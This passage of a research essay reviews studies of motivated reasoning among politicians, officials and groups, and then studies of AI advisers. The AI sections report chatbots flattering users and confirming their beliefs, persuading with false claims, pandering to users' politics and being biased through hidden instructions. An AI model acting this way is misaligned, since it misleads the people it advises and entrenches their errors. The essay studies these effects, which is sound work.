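The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer an explanation of why reasoning helps in some of these studies and not in others. According to the summary in The Scholar's Stage's *Do Not Trust Your Arguments*, they hold that human reason is poorly suited to pursuing abstract truth because it evolved to help people justify themselves, persuade others and judge whether others' arguments deserve belief.

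Someone who wants to persuade gains little by looking for objections to his own case, since the listener will supply them. The listener has to be careful, because bad arguments could mislead her. The theory therefore predicts that people will examine their own arguments less critically than other people's. A person reasoning alone collects arguments for one side and accepts them with little scrutiny. When people who disagree reason together, each side checks the other's arguments, so the better ones should win.

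Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested the claim about laziness in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote arguments for their answers. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, more often when it was invalid. They evidently had the skill to find the flaw but had not used it when they knew the argument was theirs.

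The case for group reasoning rests partly on a logic puzzle in which people must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about one in ten students working alone solved it, compared with three-quarters of small groups.

Several other findings fit this pattern. Considering the opposite makes people treat their own conclusion as a critic would, and an audience with unknown views makes them anticipate a critic's objections. The philosophers' forced delay didn't involve a critic's perspective, and it didn't help. In Ballarini and Sloman's small study of data tables, numerate people did better when they had to compare competing interpretations instead of producing one.

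The headline experiment is consistent with the theory even though people improved by thinking alone, because they were judging other people's claims, which the theory predicts they do well. In the climate experiments, however, people were less critical of someone else's argument when it supported what they already believed, so they can judge a stranger's argument as leniently as their own.

The experiments by Stanley and colleagues are harder to explain, because participants read other people's reasons against their choice and seldom changed it. Mercier and Sperber could reply that people reading printed reasons cannot get their objections answered as they could in a conversation. This is plausible, but their theory becomes difficult to refute if every failure to persuade is blamed on too little interaction.

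Groups' success on the card puzzle may not carry over to moral and political disputes. Once one member sees the right cards, he can demonstrate the answer to the others, but no demonstration settles whether eating meat is wrong. Groups also benefit only if somebody disagrees, and like-minded people may give one another more arguments for the view they share.

Even where people disagree, they choose which critics to listen to. Dutilh Novaes (2023) argues in *Can arguments change minds?* that an argument's quality alone cannot explain whether it persuades, and that how messages spread and where people direct their attention also matter. Someone who has decided that his opponents are dishonest may never consider their best argument.

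## Do people in power reason any differently?

Elected politicians and policy officials misread unwelcome data, much as ordinary adults do. The clearest difference so far is that having to justify their answers made politicians more biased, while it seems to have made the public less so. Other experiments suggest that people who feel powerful take less advice, and that like-minded groups become more extreme when they talk among themselves. No study has tested a ruling group with secure power, so any claim about one is an extrapolation from councillors, aid officials, students and volunteers.

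Politicians might reason better than other people, because they handle evidence for a living and voters can punish their mistakes. They might also reason worse, because they know more about politics and hold firmer opinions, and their parties chose them partly for those opinions. A ruling group would probably select for opinions even more strictly. Its members would have years of practice defending the ideology and mostly talk to allies.

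### Danish councillors and performance figures

For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues emailed all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils in November 2014, and 954 took part. The councils are responsible for services such as schools and elderly care, and Danish politicians have long disagreed about whether to contract these out to private firms. The researchers asked the councillors how far they preferred public to private provision, then showed them tables modelled on those in the motivated numeracy experiment.

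In one table, 47 parents were satisfied with a private school and 9 were not, while 107 were satisfied with a public school and 32 were not. The public school had more satisfied parents, but the private school had the higher share, 84% against 77%. Other councillors saw the same numbers under the neutral labels "School A" and "School B". About three-quarters of them answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no difference.

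With the real labels, councillors' accuracy depended heavily on their views. Across the different versions, they were right an estimated 84–98% of the time when the figures fully suited their views, and 38–61% of the time when the figures went most strongly against them. The pattern was similar for road maintenance, a much less heated subject, though one of the two road comparisons was not statistically significant.

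Two years later, 1,006 ordinary Danes took the same survey. They also misread the school figures, but showed no clear bias about roads. The differences between citizens and councillors were not statistically significant, so experience in office did not protect the councillors from bias or clearly make them more biased.

Baekgaard and colleagues also tested whether more evidence would help, expecting that councillors might explain away one unwelcome result but not several. The councillors compared a public and a private provider of injury rehabilitation. Some saw figures for one type of injury, and others for three or five. The better provider always succeeded with about 83% of its patients, and the other with about 75%.

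When the private provider was better, councillors who strongly favoured private provision were more accurate than those who strongly favoured public provision. The gap was 28 points when councillors saw one line of figures and 50 points when they saw five. It grew because those who favoured private provision became more accurate, while those who favoured public provision changed little.

This is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it may seem. When the public provider was better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but the growth was not statistically significant. Baekgaard and colleagues argue that honest updating cannot explain the result, because five consistent findings should persuade people more than one. But that holds only if the councillors understood the findings. On every line, the worse provider had about twice as many successful patients. A councillor who compared only those counts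 saw the same misleading hint five times and had no reason to check it if it suited him.

### Having to justify an answer

Ordinary people can become more self-critical when they expect to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan tested whether this works on politicians, using 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public. Both Danish teams wrote to the same councillors in late 2014, so many of them probably took part in both projects.

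Participants judged which of two elder care providers, one municipal and one private, had more satisfied users. The researchers warned some of them that they would have to write an argument for their answer that could be used in a discussion with someone who disagreed. The table shows the estimated share who answered correctly.

| Participants | Figures most against their views | Figures most in favour | Gap |
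|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

The improvement among the public was only marginally significant, but the two groups clearly reacted differently. In a separate experiment, the researchers recorded how long people looked at figures about two schools. Councillors who had to write a justification spent 29.3 seconds on them, and the others spent 24.3 seconds. Together, the experiments suggest that politicians who have to justify themselves think longer and become more partisan, as identity-protective cognition predicts.

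Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians reason this way because of their job. Voters punish politicians who seem inconsistent, so politicians who have to explain themselves look for ways to defend what they have already said. Tetlock's participants similarly defended a position once they had taken it.

In support of this explanation, the requirement to justify themselves made councillors with at least five years in office more biased but had no effect on those elected the year before. The experienced councillors also tended to argue from something else, such as fairness, when the figures were unwelcome. Political interest alone doesn't seem to explain the reaction, because the requirement helped the most politically interested members of the public most. These comparisons were unplanned, and the estimates for the newly elected councillors are imprecise because only about 350 of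 them were spread over six versions of the task.

Accountability can still improve politicians' behaviour if their errors have consequences. Nyhan and Reifler sent some American state legislators letters warning that misstatements could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. Those legislators were then less likely to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers. The Danish councillors only had to satisfy an imaginary opponent, and nobody was going to publish their mistakes.

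### Officials who are supposed to be impartial

Unlike politicians, who have a party line to defend, civil servants are supposed to set their politics aside. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, which ran British foreign aid. Some staff read a version of the skin-cream problem, and others read one with identical numbers about whether increasing the minimum wage had raised or lowered the incomes of the poor.

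Of the staff who read about skin cream, 65% answered correctly, compared with 45% of those who read about the minimum wage. The researchers see this as evidence of bias. But the minimum-wage problem also had a more complicated story, so staff might have found it harder whatever their politics.

A more direct test is whether staff's mistakes matched their ideology. Staff placed themselves on a ten-point scale between wanting more equal incomes and wanting larger differences as an incentive. When the data showed that the minimum wage had lowered the incomes of the poor, each step towards accepting inequality made a correct answer about 1.4 percentage points more likely. When the data showed the opposite, each step made it 1.6 points less likely. The difference between the two ends of the scale was about 13 points in the first case and 14 in the second. Ideology made no difference to how staff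 read the skin-cream data.

The gap between the ends of the scale reached 51 points among the Danish councillors. The attitude questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but perhaps a job that forbids partisanship restrains it. Staff who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, or had studied economics, were more accurate overall, but economists lost about as much accuracy as other staff when the subject was the minimum wage.

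Banuri and colleagues then tried discussion, at a retreat for the department's economists. In the morning, 81 of them answered alone, and in the afternoon 39 random pairs discussed the problem and answered again. Accuracy rose by 12%. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the problem twice, which the experiment couldn't rule out because no group repeated it without discussion. Like the card puzzle, the table has an answer that one person can demonstrate to another.

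Large organisations already require review and discussion, but Banuri and colleagues observe that officials are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and using the agenda to steer meetings. These safeguards work poorly if the people they are meant to check can choose who applies them.

### Power and the discounting of advice

Psychologists often measure advice taking by how far people move towards an adviser's answer. Someone who guesses $30,000, hears $40,000 and settles on $34,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. People usually give advice too little weight, which makes them less accurate. For example, if one person's guess is 10 too high and another's is 6 too low, their average is only 2 too high.

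People who feel more powerful seem to give less weight to advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports a study in which 63 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven universities. They then saw estimates supposedly made by another student, which were correct to the nearest hundred dollars. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards these estimates. Those who felt more powerful in their relationships moved less (a correlation of -0.33), and the data suggested that this was because they were more confident in their first answers.

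The link between power and being less open to advice was much weaker in real workplaces. See and colleagues surveyed 208 people about to begin a business degree and asked their colleagues how open these people were to advice. The correlation between power and openness was only -0.09, which was not statistically significant, though it became significant after adjustment for other factors. Colleagues also tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders. The researchers then manipulated feelings of power in two experiments and again found that power reduced advice taking. In the second, participants who felt more powerful gave less accurate final answers.

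Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, used a short writing task to make students feel more or less powerful. Some of the 107 students wrote four or five sentences about a time when they had power over someone, others wrote about a time when someone had power over them, and a control group described a trip to the supermarket. The students then guessed people's weights from photographs, with other people's estimates to help them, and could earn a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. Students who felt more powerful used those estimates less.

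In further experiments, participants who felt little power listened to experts more than to novices, while those who felt powerful discounted both equally. Tost and colleagues think powerful people treat experts as rivals, partly because the pattern weakened when the researchers made participants feel cooperative. Harvard later revoked the tenure of co-author Francesca Gino after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The finding about experts needs independent replication, but See and colleagues, working without Gino, also found that powerful people take less advice.

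Remembering a moment of authority is very different from ruling. The students could not appoint or dismiss their advisers, who had no reason to fear them, whereas a ruler's subordinates have reason to fear him and may leave out what he would not like to hear. *Concealing Corruption* (2018), by Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen, examined internal reports from a Chinese agency that passed citizens' online complaints to higher officials. The agency systematically withheld complaints of corruption that implicated local officials or their associates, so a ruler who listened to every report would still have been misinformed.

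These experiments used advice about tuition fees and body weight, so they can't show whether powerful people reject advice that conflicts with their ideology more than advice that supports it. If powerful people discounted all advice equally, flattery would influence them less too. See and colleagues mention evidence that power can make people more attentive to information that serves their goals, so a ruler who badly wanted to know the truth might use advice better than the students did.

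### When like-minded people talk

In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 Colorado citizens, most of them in groups of six (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities were further apart. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that opinions within each side also became more alike. Even people's anonymous views became more extreme, so they were not just saying what the group wanted to hear.

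This is attitude polarisation, but it need not involve motivated reasoning. Suppose six people start at even odds on a policy, and each reads a different piece of evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each is then 67% confident. If they pool their evidence, they should all reach odds of 64 to 1, or 98%, and so become more extreme by reasoning well. But if they all read the same article, they have only one piece of evidence and should stay at 67%. Members of a ruling group who read the same briefings could easily mistake each other's agreement for additional evidence.

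Social pressure may add to the effect. Banuri and colleagues cite Hastie and Sunstein's argument that people in groups hesitate to seem at odds with the others, and that discussion tends to make them more confident in their own judgement. Sunstein (2009) thinks separation strengthens the effect, because an isolated group can discredit what outsiders know, and then nothing checks the shift in its views.

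The Colorado experiment had only about ten groups and no politically mixed ones for comparison, so it can't show by itself that the drift came from like-mindedness rather than from discussion in general.

### Mixed groups with balanced briefings

America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019, suggests that discussion does not always push people apart. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, studies and discusses the issues, and answers again. Here, 523 registered voters from around the country spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*).

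According to Stanford News (2021), Democrats and Republicans started out extremely polarised on 26 of the 49 proposals in the questionnaire. After the weekend they were closer on 22 of the 26, with statistically significant movement on 19. Participants also came to dislike the other party less. Opinions that are extreme in one survey often look milder in the next by chance alone, so the researchers put the same questions to a control group that did not attend.

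The two events differed in several ways that could explain the opposite results:

- The Colorado groups were politically alike, while the voters in America in One Room talked with people from the other party.
- Participants in America in One Room received balanced briefing materials and could question experts with different views, so they heard arguments that their own side might not have raised. The Colorado groups relied mostly on what their members already knew.
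- Trained moderators ran the discussions in America in One Room and tried to stop anyone from dominating them.
- The Colorado groups tried to agree on a verdict, which rewards conformity. A deliberative poll asks only for each person's own answers.

The comparison can't show which of these features mattered most, because they occurred together. Mixed company seems the most likely, but hearing a stranger describe how a policy would affect her also teaches people something that a briefing paper may not.

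The participants' shift towards more moderate views may not have lasted. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed up the participants and found lasting effects on political engagement. But PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, describes the moderation of their views as a short-run effect and includes a discussion question about why people "ultimately went back to their old views". If they did, it was probably because they returned to their usual friends and news sources, and a ruling group would spend all its time among its own.

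### How close the evidence comes to a ruling group

American federal judges may be the closest case to a ruling group, since they hold office for life and decide real disputes. Banuri and colleagues cite research by Sunstein showing that judges appointed by either party vote more ideologically when they sit with colleagues appointed by the same party than when they sit on a mixed panel. Life tenure evidently doesn't stop colleagues from influencing them. The comparison is limited, though, because higher courts can overturn judges' decisions and judges have to give reasons. Kahan and colleagues found that judges and lawyers were less biased than the public when they assessed legal questions. This may be because their training and role require them to set politics aside, whereas a ruling group's role would require its members to uphold the ideology.

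The Danish estimates suggest how much a group's composition could matter. In a hypothetical committee of five, all the members dislike the right answer and vote on how to read a table without discussing it. Each has a 44% chance of finding the right answer, like the councillors who had to justify themselves. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right only 39% of the time, less often than a single member. If two of them are replaced by opponents who like the answer and find it 98% of the time, the majority will be right about 81% of the time. A ruling group that excluded opponents would lose this protection, and its members would probably tend to make the same mistakes.

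No experiment has studied people who were strictly selected for an ideology, have long practice in defending it, have fearful subordinates and cannot be removed from power. Even the direction in which security from removal would affect their reasoning is unclear. If fear of voters makes politicians defend what they have already said, secure rulers might find it easier to change their minds, as people who think secure power improves character would expect. But rulers also need the loyalty of allies who share the ideology, and those allies may punish a change of mind more severely than voters would.

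## Do AI advisers confirm or correct what people already believe?

Developers train AI advisers partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. As a result, AI advisers tend to flatter users or agree with what they already believe, which is called sycophancy.

Chatbots usually weaken a belief when researchers instruct them to dispute it and strengthen it when instructed to agree. Ordinary chatbots flatter their users without being told to, yet in the broadest experiment so far they still moved people away from their initial inclinations. Almost all the evidence comes from members of the public who talked with a chatbot for a few minutes.

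### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI can correct people is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to answer that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

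The experiment suggests that many believers in conspiracy theories had never heard a good answer to their own reasons. This counts against the view, which many psychologists had held, that people believe such theories to satisfy a need, such as the need to feel special, and that evidence would therefore do little. But on average, participants still thought their theory more likely than not afterward. All of them had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and someone devoted to a theory might never discuss it with a chatbot instructed to refute it.

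Later experiments tested why the conversations work. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the chatbot's instructions, and the effect disappeared only when they told it not to use facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some participants that they were talking with a human expert, which made little difference. People therefore seem to respond to the content rather than to any special trust in AI.

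However, a chatbot's arguments do not have to be true to change people's beliefs. Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot that argued for the theory raised belief in it about as much as one that argued against it lowered belief.

### Persuading voters, and the cost in accuracy

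Voting is a harder test because people's choice of candidate is close to their political identity. Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025, *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*) had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, several times the estimated effect of political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate by about 10 points.

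People thus moved against their own side, though a shift of 4 points on such a scale would change few votes. The chatbots relied mostly on claims about policy and were less persuasive when researchers barred them from using facts. Some of the claims were false, and in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than the others.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on more than 700 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring messages to the individual added much less. The most persuasive models packed their replies with information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026),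 Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money.

An AI adviser that corrects people and one that misleads them therefore persuade in much the same way, by supplying many specific claims that the listener cannot easily check. These experiments show that people shift their views when an AI argues against them, but they do not show what happens when nobody has told the AI to argue, which is how most people use it.

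### How much do chatbots flatter?

Estimates of sycophancy depend on what researchers count. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, point out that researchers have used the word for several things:

- agreeing with false claims
- endorsing what a user did in a personal quarrel
- supporting a user's existing political views
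- failing to question the way a user describes a situation

In a widely cited result, Fanous and colleagues (2025) found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases when they challenged models' answers to medical and mathematical questions. But models abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in only about 15% of cases. In the other sycophantic cases, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one, as a good adviser should.

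Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on advice about personal conduct and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 online forum posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and the community had judged that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

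The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those with a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In a related experiment, it made no difference whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

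This experiment compared a flattering adviser with an unflattering one, so it cannot show whether people would have done better with no adviser. Someone dwelling on a quarrel alone may also conclude that he was right.

Deliberate flattery affects political attitudes in a similar way. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. The experiment's 1,083 participants discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate them, one instructed to question them, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Participants rated their attitude and certainty before and after.

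Across the experiments, people who talked with a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme and more certain, while people whose chatbot questioned them became less so. In the third experiment, which separated two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts made people more extreme and validation made the conversation more enjoyable. So even a curt adviser could entrench a belief by mentioning only facts that supported it.

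*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on these political attitudes. Experiments with specially instructed chatbots show what flattery can do, but they may be weak evidence of the flattery people actually receive.

### How flattery misleads an unbiased reasoner

A person can become too sure of a belief without wanting it to be true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a game from the psychologist Peter Wason (1960), in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. After the first round, GPT-5.1 provided the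 sequences, and the researchers varied how it chose them.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the true rule | 29.5% | -56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses, and five times as many found the rule when they got random sequences. The comparison is a little weaker because there was no group without a chatbot, and because about 16% of the people who got random sequences gave no final rating, compared with about 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess.

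An unbiased person would be fooled in this experiment if she assumed that the chatbot chose its examples at random from everything the true rule allows. Suppose she suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up by two", and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12. Even numbers up to 100 can form 125,000 sequences of three, and only 48 of them go up by two. If the sequence were random, it would be about 2,600 times as likely under her rule as under the broader rule "any even numbers", so she would take it as strong evidence for her guess. But the chatbot picked the sequence because it fitted her guess, so it isn't evidence for either rule.

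Batista and Griffiths also show that a population of such users learns nothing on average. If people guess each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it, and the chatbot shows them examples of whatever they guessed, the examples will follow exactly the pattern they already expected. Each person still becomes surer of her own guess.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to long conversations, to explain cases in which people came to hold outlandish beliefs after weeks of talking with a chatbot. In its computer simulation, an ideal reasoner starts out considering a true claim and a false one equally likely. In each of 100 rounds, she says which claim she currently favours and the chatbot replies with one fact. Each fact shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 towards one claim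 or the other, so she becomes 99% sure of the false claim if the facts supporting it ever outnumber those opposing it by 12.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half the simulations when the chatbot always told the user what she wanted to hear, inventing facts if necessary. Even a chatbot that flattered her in one reply out of ten raised the risk significantly.

Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but did not remove it. In each round of the simulation, the chatbot chooses between two facts, each with a 40% chance of supporting the false claim. At least one will support it 64% of the time (1 - 0.6 × 0.6). A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can therefore support the false claim in 64% of its replies, which is enough to keep moving a mistaken user toward it. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but some risk remained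 because she knows that it selects its facts but not how much.

The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. A hundred replies from one chatbot may all be worthless, just as a hundred studies by one research team may be, and a user who checked them against a newspaper or with a colleague would be much harder to mislead. The simulation shows that flattery could entrench the beliefs of people who reason perfectly, but not how often this happens.

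### Thirty decisions with a flattering adviser

Conlon and Schwardmann measured how ordinary flattery affects people's decisions. They recruited about 1,500 American adults in March 2026 and used 30 decision problems from earlier economics research, to avoid picking problems likely to give a particular result. Participants might divide money between savings and shares, estimate someone's tax bill, decide how much to give a stranger, or rate a policy that raised incomes but caused inflation. Many of the decisions involved real money.

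Each person faced ten of the problems. After reading one, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving the stranger little or a substantial amount. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, to talk first with an ordinary chatbot, or to talk first with one also instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The conversations lasted about three minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

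The researchers listed 201 considerations that bear on the 30 decisions and used another AI model to record which ones came up in each conversation. They checked a sample of these records against human ratings. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it suited the user's leaning.

They then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups differed by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's choices vary. If flattery entrenches people, talking with a chatbot should widen this gap.

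| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of considerations that suited the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Extra likelihood of raising a consideration that suited the user | 29 points | 59 points |
| Change in the gap, compared with no chatbot | -0.22 standard deviations | -0.03 (indistinguishable from zero) |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, with both sides moving towards each other by similar amounts. The gap narrowed at the lenient 10% significance level in ten of the 30 problems, when chance alone would produce one or two. It widened at that level in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about where it was without any chatbot, so flattery does push people apart, but only enough to roughly offset the conversation's other effects.

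Few experts predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that it would push people further apart. Only six expected it to bring people together and sycophancy to work against this.

### Why the flattery did not win

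Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. On problems with a correct answer, people who talked with the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. They were also more certain of their decisions, whether or not the problem had a correct answer.

The data fit other explanations less well. The more sycophantic chatbot moved people less, but it should have moved them more if flattery had irritated them into changing their minds. People also moved less when more of the chatbot's points were on their side, but the content of the conversation shouldn't have mattered if they had only needed extra time to think. More random choices after the conversations could have narrowed the gap, but they would not have made answers more accurate.

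A chatbot that flatters its users can still moderate their views. Suppose there are six good reasons on each side of a decision, and a user already knows five on her own side and one on the other. The chatbot picks four reasons from her side and two from the other at random. Most of what she hears supports her, but on average only 0.67 of the supporting reasons will be new to her, compared with 1.67 of the opposing ones. If the chatbot instead gave five supporting reasons and one opposing reason, she would hear an average of 0.83 new reasons on each side, and the conversation would leave her view unchanged. Conlon and Schwardmann found roughly this pattern.

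The same example suggests why the result may not extend to a movement's beliefs. A committed member has usually heard the main objections already and learned the movement's replies. If he knows all six reasons on each side, the chatbot can flatter him but has no new reasons to offer. Participants in the experiment had formed their leanings minutes earlier, on problems such as how to divide savings, and no friend or ally cared what they chose. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity.

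Moving people towards the middle is also not the same as correcting them. If someone who wants to give a stranger most of her money ends up giving less, the chatbot has not corrected a mistake, because she hadn't made one. Accuracy is better evidence of correction, and by that measure the more sycophantic chatbot looks worse. It made people more certain than the ordinary chatbot did but reduced their errors by less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

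Finally, each conversation was short and started afresh. The effect was no weaker in the last five problems than in the first five, but participants had no ongoing relationship with the chatbot. Researchers at Penn State observed 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and found that four of five models became more agreeable when given the earlier conversation as context. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment, but it concerned people's close relationships, not their political beliefs.

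### When correction fails

An adviser loses influence if people think it belongs to the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party weakened its corrections of economic misconceptions. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. The warning had about the same effect on strong and weak partisans. A movement could therefore partly protect its members from an AI's corrections by calling the AI biased, without answering its arguments.

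The design of the conversation matters too. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue for either their own view or the opposite view on issues such as postal voting, either against a chatbot or in an essay. People who argued for their own view against a chatbot moved further towards the other side, and their feelings about the two camps also drew closer together. The researchers had expected playing devil's advocate to moderate people more, as it had in classroom debates.

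The likely reason is that the chatbot always argued against the position the participant was defending, so it supported people's own beliefs only when they played devil's advocate. A collaborative tone made playing devil's advocate more effective, but a cash bonus did not improve feelings towards opponents. Overall, the conversations with AI did not improve those feelings significantly more than the essays did. This comparison is weak because only 58 people wrote essays.

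People may not change their minds even when criticism comes from their own side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot about an issue that mattered to them. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. People felt warmer towards the other party after talking with a chatbot from that party that agreed with them. After talking with one from their own party that disagreed with them, they felt cooler towards their own party and thought its members' views were further from theirs.

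People's own positions did not change noticeably in any of these cases. Those who heard a fellow partisan disagree apparently concluded that the party was less like them, not that they were wrong. Almost all the effects had disappeared a month later. Research on conspiracy beliefs found large and lasting effects, but the chatbot in that research tried to refute each person's own evidence, while Kim and colleagues' chatbot only expressed a view in a few civil exchanges.

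### Do people choose advisers that agree with them?

In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk with them. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This combination is worrying because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy has more effect on people who think their adviser is objective. Cheng's participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again.

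Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. People may like some agreement but not unlimited praise, and ordinary chatbots may already supply about the amount they like. When Conlon and Schwardmann put the same opening messages to 54 other models, every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. They found no clear trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

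These experiments did not quite test whether people pick an AI that shares their politics, because the chatbots differed in how they treated the user and were not presented as belonging to a party. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closer, finding that people who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their party were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and less supportive of politicians using it to gather information on policy. This suggests that partisans would avoid an adviser they associated with their opponents, but the researchers did not offer them another adviser.

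People may not have to choose among AI advisers, because a single product can adapt to each user. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, examined how these systems adopt the political framing of the person they are talking with. Two users with opposite views could use the same chatbot, regard it as neutral and hear different accounts of the same issue. Ruling groups could go further and commission an adviser built to their own specification.

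An AI adviser's bias can also influence people who did not choose it. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans use versions of ChatGPT with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* explains that the researchers created the bias with hidden instructions and, in one task, asked about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, on which few people had firm views. According to the University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views*, members of both parties leaned towards the bias of the chatbot they had used. Party loyalty did little to prevent this when people had no settled opinion and did not know that the chatbot was biased.

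### Does the user's sophistication matter?

None of these experiments directly tested whether more numerate or reflective people respond differently to an AI adviser, but a few comparisons come close.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the bias warning's effect depended on how much people said they knew about the topic. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure, since people who hold a misconception may think they know the subject well.

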